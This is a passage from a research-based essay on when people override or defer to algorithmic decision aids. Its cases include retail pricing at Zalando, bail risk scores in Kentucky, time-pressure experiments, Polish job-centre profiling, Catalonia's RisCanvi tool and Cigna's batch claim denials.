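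Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the comparison of decisions with and without the tool, because the law did not permit a trial in which the algorithm decided. Differences in harm to children by race, ethnicity, sex and income appeared to shrink with the tool, but these changes could be due to chance. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result, which the researchers traced to an error in how a statistical command handled their data.

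### Overrides in shops, bakeries and warehouses

Firms can stop people from overriding an algorithm and see what happens to profits, an experiment that courts and child protection agencies mostly can't run. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied merchants at a car-parts retailer who could overrule a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides significantly reduced profits overall. The merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products, but better on products whose sales were still growing.

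This fits the condition for improving on an aid. When a part is new, a tool that learns from past sales has little data, but a merchant may know which cars are becoming popular. Once a part has sold steadily for years, the merchant is less likely to know anything the data do not already reflect. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, an undated research summary based on records from a large retailer, describes a similar pattern. Managers' overrides improved forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were uncertain, and worsened them when managers were responding to pressure from others or to badly designed incentives.

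Some private information is hard to put into any database. In *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025) analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe and interviewed people who worked there. The workers overruled the forecasts deliberately, using what they could see, smell or touch and what they knew about the situation. They also had aims other than efficiency that mattered to them as bakers. Like a judge's leniency towards young defendants, an override that serves such aims is not a forecasting mistake, even if it costs money. Schmitt and colleagues identify what bakers added to the forecasts but give no figures for whether it made the forecasts more accurate.

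Workers may also depart from an instruction because it is awkward to carry out. At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm chose which items packers should put in which box, and in what order, to fill the boxes efficiently. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some packers had more information than the algorithm and found a better solution. Others were unable or unwilling to follow a complicated packing plan exactly, and took a larger box. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

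Sun and colleagues changed the algorithm instead of forbidding workers to switch boxes. Their new version predicted which packages the workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

The original algorithm's plans were efficient only if packers could carry them out quickly. In such cases, frequent overrides are evidence of a fault in the aid, even when an individual override slows the work. After the redesign, packers still changed the box for nearly a quarter of the packages it targeted.

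### Useful overrides within a poor average

The manager with the loaves made five overrides. The festival order was good, but the other four were bad hunches, so her average was poor. Someone who looked only at that average would take away her power to override, which would prevent the good override as well as the bad ones. The online fashion retailer Zalando tested whether it could separate good overrides from bad ones.

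An algorithm sets most of Zalando's prices, separately for each country. Category managers, who each specialise in one part of fashion such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it, but only to lower a price further. They may know about a new trend before it affects sales. But they set the same discount in every country, even where demand differs, and some distrust the algorithm. Their overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

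*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments at the retailer Zalando. Both used a ranking of the managers' discounts, based on the difference in profit margin, as implied by Zalando's forecasts, between the algorithm's price and the manager's. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries, all from the half with the worst predictions. Zalando blocked the managers' discounts for a randomly chosen group of these products, without telling the managers. The second lasted 13 days and covered 650,000 products in eight countries. This time Zalando blocked every proposed discount in the treatment group, whatever its ranking.

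| Discounts blocked | Effect on sales | Effect on revenue | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: predicted worse half | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all approved discounts | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: predicted worse half | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: predicted better half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The figures are for products that the managers would have discounted. In the second experiment, the average effect on profit was too uncertain to show whether managers helped or hurt. But blocking the discounts that had better predictions reduced profit by about a third, so these overrides had been making money. From the first experiment alone, Zalando could have concluded that its managers should leave prices alone.

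The 237% gain in the first experiment is large partly because the base was small, as one half of these products would have made a loss on average. In the second experiment, blocking discounts from the same half of the ranking raised profit by only about 11%, which could be chance. Both experiments were also very short for a business that sells seasonal clothes. Managers sometimes discount products to clear excess stock, and blocking the discount leaves that stock in the warehouse, where it may need a deeper discount later. Measuring profit over two weeks would miss that cost and make blocking look better than it was.

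The good discounts also may not have reflected private information. Zalando limits how far its algorithm can change a price in one week and how large a discount it can set. Huelden and colleagues think managers may help by going beyond these limits when there is good reason to. If so, some of the managers' advantage comes from having more freedom than the algorithm, and the firm might get part of that gain by loosening the limits.

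A filter like Zalando's can be useful even if it cannot recognise private information directly. It can spot a discount that makes sense in one country but not in the eleven others, because the algorithm has forecasts for all of them. It would help less with the loaves, because the festival order and the four hunches are each 20 loaves above the tool's forecast. The tool has no data on festivals, so it would predict the same loss from all five. To tell them apart, the shop would have to ask the manager for her reason each time and later check which kinds of reason had come with better orders.

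## How blame and responsibility affect reliance

A decision aid can change the consequences a decision-maker faces for a mistake, as well as what she believes about the case. A shop manager who overrides a sales forecast mostly wants to predict sales accurately, but a judge who overrides a risk score also has to consider whom people will blame if the defendant commits a crime.

### Mistakes that people can see

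In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, who set a man's bail at $7,500 in August 2018. The man could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can prove that he would have come to court and stayed out of trouble without bail, but anyone could have seen the mistake if the judge had released him and he had committed a crime. Lenders are in a similar position, because refusing a loan cannot lead to a default.

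A simple rule shows how a recommendation can affect such decisions. Suppose a judge releases a defendant if

*p*(*C* − *b*) < *d*

where *p* is the chance of misconduct, *C* is the personal cost to her of a bad release, *b* is the blame that the recommendation removes, and *d* is the cost to her of detaining someone. If *C* is 10 and *d* is 2, then without a recommendation she releases anyone whose risk is below 2/10, or 20%. If a recommendation to release removes 3 units of blame, the threshold rises to 2/7, or about 29%. She would now release a defendant with a 25% risk whom she would otherwise have detained, although her estimate of the risk is the same.

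A recommendation to detain could have the opposite effect, because a bad release looks worse when the judge went against advice. If this adds 3 units of blame, the threshold falls to 2/13, or about 15%. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over low bail for someone who later committed a lethal crime. Critics argued, among other things, that the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

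Albright's own model is similar but assumes that judges care only about their reputation, which is probably too strong. If nobody can show that a detention was a mistake, a judge who cared only about her reputation would have little reason to release anyone. Judges who release defendants must also care about something else, such as crowded jails or fairness to the defendant.

### Recommendations added to existing scores in Kentucky

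Most courts introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which changed decisions. Kentucky introduced scores first. Court officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 by answering 12 yes-or-no questions. They then phoned a judge and could say whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but could not give the exact score.

In June 2011, a state law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, while making no recommendation for people at high risk. Judges who disagreed had to give a reason, but a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough. Following the law would have required a large change, since 90% of cases were low or moderate risk and judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. Recommending it only for scores below 4 would have matched existing practice.

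Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level, so this law should have changed nothing if recommendations influence judges only by informing them of risk. If recommendations also remove blame from judges, the law should have made them more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants.

Albright tested this with about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same. The law also required police to stop arresting people for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out. In low- and moderate-risk cases, the rate of release without money bail started at 31% and rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases.

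Defendants who scored 13 and 14 make a closer comparison, because they pose nearly the same risk but only those who scored 13 had a recommendation after the law. The judge also heard "moderate" for a 13 and "high" for a 14, and past felony convictions were more common at 14. These differences existed before the law too, so subtracting the earlier gap between the groups removes their effect. The table shows how much more often defendants just below each cut-off were released without money bail.

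| Cut-off | What changes at the cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 | Risk level and past felonies; after the law, also the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Between 5 and 6 | Risk level | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the upper cut-off, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 were released without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

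Some of that growth may still come from information, because the law also required officers to mention the risk level, which had been optional. Defendants on both sides of the lower cut-off got the same recommendation, so the gap there helps to measure the effect of this information. That gap was about 80% as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had already been hearing the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%.

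That range is less certain than it looks because it was calculated as if the 80% were exact, even though the change at the lower cut-off could be due to chance and the data cover less than three months before the law. If judges had heard the risk level in only half of the earlier cases, the same calculation would give a range that includes zero effect.

A separate check makes an effect of zero unlikely. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the listed risk factors. Judges hardly need a label to see that these people are low risk, yet the group's rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

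Judges still departed from many recommendations. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The actual increase was smaller than the increase in release without money bail, probably in part because some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

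### Other reasons to follow a recommendation

The Kentucky study separates the effect of recommendations from that of risk information, but it does not isolate blame from other reasons to follow a recommendation. McKay quotes Albright's suggestion that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature had the right to set policy, or because the recommendation persuaded them that money bail was more harmful than they had realised.

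In the simple rule, that would raise *d*, the cost of detention, instead of lowering the cost of a bad release. Raising *d* from 2 to about 2.9 moves the threshold from 20% to 29%, as does removing 3 units of blame. Bail records alone cannot show which of the two happened. The safer conclusion seems to be the one in a more recent abstract of Albright's paper, which says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions" and does not mention liability.

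Albright also cites Hausman's study of American immigration detention, in which release rates fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release. The tool's risk predictions changed at the same time, so that case cannot show how much the recommendations mattered.

Differences between judges may also help show how blame affects reliance. In a 2024 draft, Albright estimated that the law raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

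Most of the racial difference in the law's effect arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations for defendants of all races. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded by about 4 points less. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75%, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

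Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may expect a recommendation to give them less political cover. That would fit the blame explanation, but the evidence is weak. These counties are also more urban, and judges' responses were no longer significantly linked to the share of Black defendants, in the statistical sense, once the analysis accounted for whether a county was rural. City judges may have had other reasons to ignore the law.

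### Judges before an election

Voters can punish a judge for a bad release, so judges should have more to lose from one when they face an election. Angelova and colleagues compared 17 bail judges who were up for re-election in 2017 with 38 who were not. The two groups heard similar cases, and the tool recommended detention for 20% of the defendants in each. Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow these recommendations. Their decisions soon returned to normal, which suggests that they had not learned anything lasting about the tool's value.

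Pretrial misconduct changed little, and the researchers conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively. There was room for improvement, since most bail judges in their larger study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

But the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Suppose judges detained an extra 10% of the people whom the tool recommended detaining, which would be only 2 in every 100 defendants. If 30% of those extra detainees would have committed misconduct, the overall rate would fall by 0.6 percentage points. That change would be hard to detect in the 9,513 cases that Angelova and colleagues had from the judges facing re-election, which were spread over 33 months, or fewer than 900 a quarter.

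The judges may not have been using the recommendation as protection either. In the simple rule, raising *C* from 10 to 15 lowers the threshold from 20% to about 13% even without a recommendation. A nervous judge will probably detain more people with long criminal records, whom the tool often recommends detaining. Her decisions would then match the tool more often even if she never looked at it. All the judges had the tool, so the study cannot rule this out. It is good evidence that elections affect bail decisions, but weaker evidence that elections make judges rely more on the tool.

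*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a qualitative study of four large American criminal courts, describes how judges use risk scores to manage their own legitimacy. Managing legitimacy may involve more than avoiding blame for a single bad release.

### Senior staff who rejected good advice

Following a recommendation does not protect people who are still held responsible for the result. Allen and Choudhury studied 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*. The workers resolved "tickets", or requests for help with problems such as a failed server. The company had a "runbook", or set of instructions, for fixing most problems, but there were more than 7,000 runbooks and finding the right one could take half an hour. A new tool listed the most likely runbooks for each ticket and carried out the one the worker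 chose.

Most participants had four tickets to resolve by hand and four nearly identical ones to resolve with the tool. The tool's top recommendation was right about 90% of the time, though nobody told the workers this. Overall, they resolved about as many tickets with the tool as without it. Workers with moderate experience did better with it, those with the least experience did worse, and those with ten or more years did about the same.

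Both the newest and the most experienced workers often rejected the tool's whole list, even when the top recommendation was correct. New workers tended to reject it for harder tickets, which took other people an average of nine minutes longer than the tickets the new workers attempted. The most experienced workers rejected the list about as often for easy tickets as for hard ones, so difficulty does not seem to have been their reason. When they attempted a ticket with the tool, they were more likely than newer workers to resolve it, although this difference was not quite statistically significant in the strictest analysis.

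In interviews, senior workers said they were responsible for making sure a fix did not damage connected systems. One asked what would happen if a runbook brought down a key server, and added that an inexperienced employee "will never think like that". Another said that workers "cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook".

Their caution could be reasonable. Suppose the tool is wrong one time in ten and a worker cannot tell when. Using it saves her 30 minutes of searching, so she should search by hand if dealing with the repairs and blame from a wrong runbook would take her more than 300 minutes, or five hours. A server failure could easily take longer than that. A junior colleague who expects a supervisor to deal with the consequences might sensibly accept the same recommendation.

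The experiment also exaggerated the consequences of rejecting the tool's advice. The organisers made sure every list included the correct runbook, so rejecting the whole list always counted as a failure. At work, somebody could still resolve the ticket by hand later.

The evidence that accountability caused the rejections comes mainly from these interviews. Allen and Choudhury did not vary how much responsibility workers had, and senior workers also said they trusted their own understanding of the systems over the tool. Overconfidence could also explain the rejections, and people may prefer to attribute them to responsibility. A clearer test would tell a randomly chosen group of senior workers that the company, rather than they, would answer for any damage the tool caused.

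### Checking and defensive agreement

Whether holding people accountable makes them check an aid's output should depend on what they get blamed for. Suppose a recommendation is wrong one time in ten, and a check that always finds the error takes 1 unit of effort. If the decision-maker faces a penalty equivalent to 20 units of effort for a wrong decision, regardless of who suggested it, skipping the check brings an average penalty of 2 units, so checking is worthwhile. If the penalty drops to 5 units when she has followed the recommendation, skipping the check brings an average penalty of only 0.5 units, and she has no selfish reason to check.

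Blame can also lead to defensive agreement, which means following a recommendation one thinks is wrong because it is safer to do so. Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 18%. With no recommendation, her threshold for detention is 20%, so under the simple rule she would release him. If the tool recommends detention and her threshold falls to 15%, she detains him. More careful checking would not change this decision, because she already disagrees with the tool.

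Laboratory experiments give some support to this distinction. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that laypeople followed a program more when paid to agree with it, but not when paid for correct answers. Blaming people for overrides might have the same effect as paying them to agree. The result for correct answers does not show that accountability for accuracy is useless, since the participants had little to check.

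The pilots studied by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues could check the automation against their instruments, but making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable did check more, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The flights were also simulated and put no one's career at risk, so the pilots' behaviour may be a poor guide to how pilots respond to the threat of real blame.

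The field studies involve real consequences, but none of them randomly varied who would take the blame. They also measured what people decided more than how carefully they checked the recommendations. A Kentucky judge who followed a recommendation may have thought hard about the case or hardly at all, and the court's records would be the same either way. It is therefore unclear how much of the extra leniency came from judges trying to avoid blame.

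The rules for overriding an aid may affect how much people rely on it. Judges in Kentucky had to give a reason only when they departed from a recommendation, which made agreeing slightly easier than disagreeing. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove that difference, though a judge could satisfy either requirement with a stock phrase.

Accountability is also unlikely to increase checking when workers have nothing useful to check. The IT tool showed senior workers a short label for each runbook, such as "Start AWS Cluster", but not the steps it would carry out. A worker who had to answer for the result could run the instructions without seeing them or reject them, and many rejected them. Allen and Choudhury suggest that experienced staff would accept more advice if the tool were more transparent or gave them more control, but they did not test either change.

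## How workload and time pressure affect review

Checking an aid's output takes time, and rejecting it often takes more. A reviewer with a long list of cases may therefore accept recommendations she would have questioned on a quieter day, even if nobody would blame her for overriding them.

Pressure to work faster can change decisions in three ways. A reviewer with less time for each case may miss errors. A reviewer who notices an error may still let it stand, because overriding the aid may take longer than accepting its recommendation. In Allegheny County, for example, staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory screen-in. Finally, managers who expect the aid to save time may give each reviewer more cases, which leaves less time to check each one and to override the aid.

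### A day of 480 minutes

Suppose a reviewer works 480 minutes a day and needs 3 minutes to accept a recommendation, or 15 to override it and write down her reasons. If she has *n* cases and overrides *x* of them, she needs 3(*n* − *x*) + 15*x* minutes. She can finish them in a day only if *x* is at most 40 − *n*/4. The last column of the table assumes that the aid is wrong in 15% of cases.

| Cases in the day | Most overrides she can make | As a share of cases | Wrong recommendations |
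|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 75% | 6 |
| 80 | 20 | 25% | 12 |
| 120 | 10 | 8% | 18 |
| 160 | 0 | 0% | 24 |

With up to 100 cases a day, the reviewer has time to correct every error if she can spot each one within three minutes. With 120 cases, she must leave at least 8 of the 18 errors in place, however careful she is. If shorter paperwork cut the time for an override from 15 minutes to 6, she could make 40 overrides in a day of 120 cases, more than the 18 she would need.

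The example also shows how an aid can lead to an excessive caseload. Reviewing 80 cases with 12 overrides takes 384 minutes, which leaves 96 minutes spare. A manager who allows 3 minutes a case would fill that time with 32 more cases. The reviewer would then have 112 cases and time for only 12 overrides, while the aid would make about 17 errors. Managers may not notice the problem if they trust the reviewer to catch every error. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that organisations may wrongly assume that human operators will always detect and correct an automated system's errors.

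### Experiments with time limits

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 online participants pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the photographs showed the same person, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. The figures for first answers below are calculated from the paper's reported averages.

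| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Participants with the least time changed their answers most often and gained the most from the system, but their initial answers were also wrong more often. By a rough calculation, participants switched to the system's answer in about half of the cases where they disagreed with it, whether they had seen the faces for two seconds or ten. The time limit seems to have increased reliance mainly by making participants' own answers worse, and less by making participants more willing to defer.

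When the system was wrong, its answer reduced the number of correct responses by 44% with a two-second time limit, 45% with five seconds and 31% with ten. People may accept more errors under time pressure, but the difference could be due to chance, because the system made only two errors at each time limit. An earlier version of the experiment with an easier set of faces gave no statistically significant results.

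Professionals also moved further towards an aid's estimates under time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. They had a 10-second countdown for half the images. A measure similar to the weight of advice averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

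Part of that increase may not reflect greater reliance on the AI. The measure counts any change between the two estimates, even one away from the AI's figure, so it would also rise if haste made people's estimates more erratic. No group made the second estimate without AI, so the study cannot rule this out.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after wrong advice. They counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a common DNA test. Experts switched from right to wrong in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) without the countdown and in 19 of 280 with it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe, but with only 19 cases in each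 group and a very wide spread, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Across all the images, the experts' average error was lower with AI than when they worked alone, falling from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure led participants to rely more on AI advice, but also to use it less appropriately and decide less accurately. Participants who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but they also became less accurate overall.

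Some earlier studies found that people relied on automation less, not more, when time was short. Part of this conflict may arise because time pressure keeps people closer to whichever came first, the recommendation or their own decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency clinicians, compares two earlier experiments. When participants saw a recommendation at the start, time pressure may have made them less likely to depart from it. When they made their own decision first, they were more likely to switch to the recommendation if they had more time.

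The newer results fit this explanation fairly well. The pathologists could see the AI's figure when they made their second estimate. The participants who matched faces answered first, but they had unlimited time to respond to the system.

Asking people to decide before they see a recommendation is one way to reduce over-reliance. But it also slows them down, as *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) points out, so it is harder to use when they have little time.

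Time pressure can reduce the benefit of an aid that takes effort to use. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants answered clinical questions alone and then with a system for searching the medical literature. Searching raised the share of correct answers by 28.6 percentage points under low time pressure but by only 10.3 under high pressure. The facial recognition system, which helped most when people were rushed, gave a ready answer, while the search system returned material that participants still had to read.

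Researchers can also increase workload by adding a second task. According to Rosbach and colleagues, most research links automation bias to multitasking. It also occurs when people have only one task, and one suggested reason is that some output is hard to verify. If so, a second task is one of several things that can leave a person with too little attention to check the output.

These experiments suggest that time pressure makes people rely more on advice in general, whether the advice is right or wrong. People seem to respond more to their own uncertainty than to the quality of the advice. In the face-matching experiment, participants changed about 30% of their guesses to match the system when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. They changed 6.7% of the answers they had called definite in both cases. Greater reliance will therefore tend to help when the aid is much better than the hurried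 person and harm when it is worse. There is too little evidence on wrong advice alone to rule out an extra effect of time pressure there.

In the face-matching and pathology experiments, rejecting advice took no more effort than accepting it, and no participant had a queue of cases waiting. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in clinics usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. The experiments therefore cannot show what happens when overriding advice takes time from the next person in the queue.

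### Job centres in Poland

In 2014, Poland's job centres began to use a scoring system that placed each unemployed person in one of three groups. The group determined what help the person could apply for, and the third group, about 30% of the unemployed, got very little in practice. The score was meant as advice that clerks could accept or change. *Poland*, an article by a researcher for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, cites early statistics in which clerks changed the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. They rarely did so mainly because they lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

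The low rate is what one would expect from the 480-minute day, but fear would produce the same rate, and the statistics cannot separate the two explanations. Agreement did not reflect enthusiasm for profiling. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change.

The national rate also combines offices that used the score differently. In many, the computer effectively decided, while in others staff treated the score as one part of a wider assessment. Some staff adjusted decisions to meet the expectations of the unemployed person. Clerks could do this before the score appeared, because they entered the answers from an interview. For example, they had to match the person's reply about the main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 set options. A clerk who chose an option with the final group in mind would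 have influenced the result without overriding it.

*How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, argues that research on human oversight has focused on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their circumstances. It identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that affected how staff supervised the algorithm. More training in spotting errors would do little to help a clerk who had no time to act on them. After criticism from auditors and campaigners and a ruling by the Constitutional Court, the government decided to abolish the scoring system by December 2019.

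### Prisons in Catalonia

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, harm himself or be violent in prison. Psychologists, social workers and others interview inmates every six months and enter their findings, and the program rates the risk as low, medium or high. About a hundred staff, called validators, then decide whether that rating fits the information. In 2021, AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quoted an official, Jordi Camps, as saying that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's result in at least 95% of cases.

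That figure is one official's estimate, and it doesn't show that the validators were short of time. They may agree with the program so often partly because it works from their colleagues' professional judgements. If a psychologist has already recorded all her concerns about an inmate, a validator may have little reason to change the result.

A low override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. In a later report by the newspaper Ara, government sources put RisCanvi's success at 75–80%. If that means 20 to 25 of every 100 results are wrong, validators who change at most 5 of every 100 must leave at least 15 errors in place. But some of those errors may be impossible to detect at the time, because nobody can tell from a file which of two similar men will reoffend.

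The validators would have a better chance of catching errors that follow a pattern. An audit of data from 2015 to 2020, described by Euronews (2024), found no serious discriminatory bias by age, gender or nationality, but it found that the tool underestimated the risk that young people and women would harm themselves. If the validators were checking carefully and knew their inmates well, they should have raised the risk level more often for these groups. A breakdown of their few overrides by age and gender would show whether they did.

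RisCanvi assessments take a lot of staff time because the full version has 43 items. Karimi Haghighi and Castillo (2021) studied whether prisons could reassess only the inmates whose risk was most likely to have changed. Their models could halve the number of assessments while missing about 14% of changes. Prisons could spend the time saved on the remaining cases or use it for something else.

### Medication alerts in hospitals

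Too much work can also make people reject an aid's output. When a drug alert interrupts a doctor, she can often override it with a click or two, while acting on it means reading the warning, checking the patient's record and perhaps choosing another drug. Doctors in many hospitals override most of the medication alerts they see. The habit of overriding alerts after seeing too many unimportant ones is called alert fatigue.

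Suppose a doctor sees 60 alerts in a shift, of which 3 matter, and needs two minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take two hours, or 40 minutes for each useful alert. If she dismissed each in five seconds, she would finish in five minutes but miss all three. A doctor who picked out the three that matter would still override 95% of alerts, which looks almost the same in the hospital's records as overriding all of them.

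If the hospital removed 40 of the useless alerts, checking the rest would take 40 minutes, and a larger share of them would deserve attention. That would probably do more good than asking doctors to take all 60 seriously, but the hospital might remove an alert that matters.

Overloaded job centre clerks and hospital doctors thus both tend to take the quicker action, which is accepting the aid's advice for the clerks and dismissing it for the doctors. People may also abandon an aid altogether, as some radiologists did when using it took extra time.

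### Batch denials at Cigna

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PXDX compared each test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged claims that did not match Cigna's list of acceptable combinations. According to former employees, the doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

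One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At one minute per claim, reviewing them would have taken her about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled.

Polish clerks were supposed to review each result but mostly lacked the time, whereas Cigna's system seems to have been designed partly to avoid individual review. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that doctors and nurses did not review these claims and that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. The system made it cheap to deny small claims. Former executives said Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay many of them, because processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars.

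Although opening every file may add little when doctors have already decided that a test is useless for a certain condition, reviewing only the rule can miss what a file contains. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with bone pain. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, but an independent reviewer later found the test medically necessary.

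Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that its doctors did not reject claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The company declined to answer further questions about the process.

In May 2023, a committee of the House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents about PXDX. ProPublica reported that the committee's chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of requests for advance approval, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Cigna therefore reversed around 16% of all such denials. These figures do not give an error rate for PXDX, because they come from a different kind of review and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Cigna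 expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial.

According to The Hospitalist, two members of Cigna's health plans brought a class action in California, alleging that the company had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding. Other insurers leave similar reviews to contractors.

### What a low override rate can mean

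The evidence against Cigna's process is strong because it includes the time spent on review and former doctors' accounts of what they did. An override rate alone would have been much weaker evidence, because a reviewer who checks carefully and one who overrides at random can have the same rate. If an aid is wrong in 30 of 1,000 cases and each reviewer overrides 20 (2%), the careful reviewer might correct 18 errors, while the random one would correct fewer than one on average.

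Agreement with an aid does not show that it changed anyone's mind, because the judge in Dane County mostly made the recommended decision even without seeing the recommendation. An agency could test whether an aid affects decisions by having staff decide a random sample of cases before they see its output. If staff disagree with the aid in 20% of these cases but override it in only 1% when they can see its output, the output is affecting their decisions. The agency would still have to find out which decisions were better.

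Records of whether a reviewer opened the file, and for how long, can show that she had no chance to check it. They are weaker evidence that she checked it well, because a file can stay open while she does something else. A second reviewer who does not know the outcome could re-examine a random sample of accepted cases, which would include people who never appeal. The sample would have to be large if errors are rare, since 200 cases with a 3% error rate would contain only about six errors.

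An agency could test whether workload is responsible by comparing the same reviewers on busy and quiet days. If the cases are alike, a careful reviewer with enough time should override about the same share on both. In the 480-minute example, a reviewer who corrects every error would override 15% of recommendations on a day with 80 cases but could override at most 8% on a day with 120. A fall like this would be good evidence that lack of time had changed her decisions, but it would not show whether she had stopped noticing errors or had noticed them and let them stand. Letting her mark a case as doubtful with one click, without giving reasons, could help the agency tell which had happened.

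## How managers, professions and routines inside an organisation shape use

In most laboratory experiments on decision aids, the researcher enters the data, and a single participant sees the output and decides. In a court or a company, several people share this work. One person enters the data, another may change the recommendation before the decision-maker sees it, and a third may check how often staff override it. Managers assign these tasks, and professions and offices develop their own habits for doing them. Much of the evidence on these arrangements comes from ethnographies.

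### Pretrial officers in Virginia

Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied the staff who prepare risk scores for American judges. She interviewed 74 people, 48 in Virginia and 26 across 11 other states. She also visited eight jurisdictions, where she shadowed pretrial officers, attended bail hearings and went to two jails.

Virginia's pretrial officers use the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, which is separate from the sentencing tool that Stevenson and Doleac studied. Part of its score comes from an interview with the defendant, usually in jail, about matters such as work and drug use. Several people can affect the outcome before the case reaches the judge.

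| Step | Who acts | What they can change | What the records are likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging the interview | Jail staff | Whether the defendant gets a score at all | That the defendant declined |
| Answering the tool's questions | Pretrial officer | The score | The final answers, but perhaps not earlier ones |
| Making the recommendation | Pretrial officer | The recommendation, by a formal override | The override and the reason for it |
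| Writing the report | Pretrial officer | How the judge reads the recommendation | The text, which does not count as an override |
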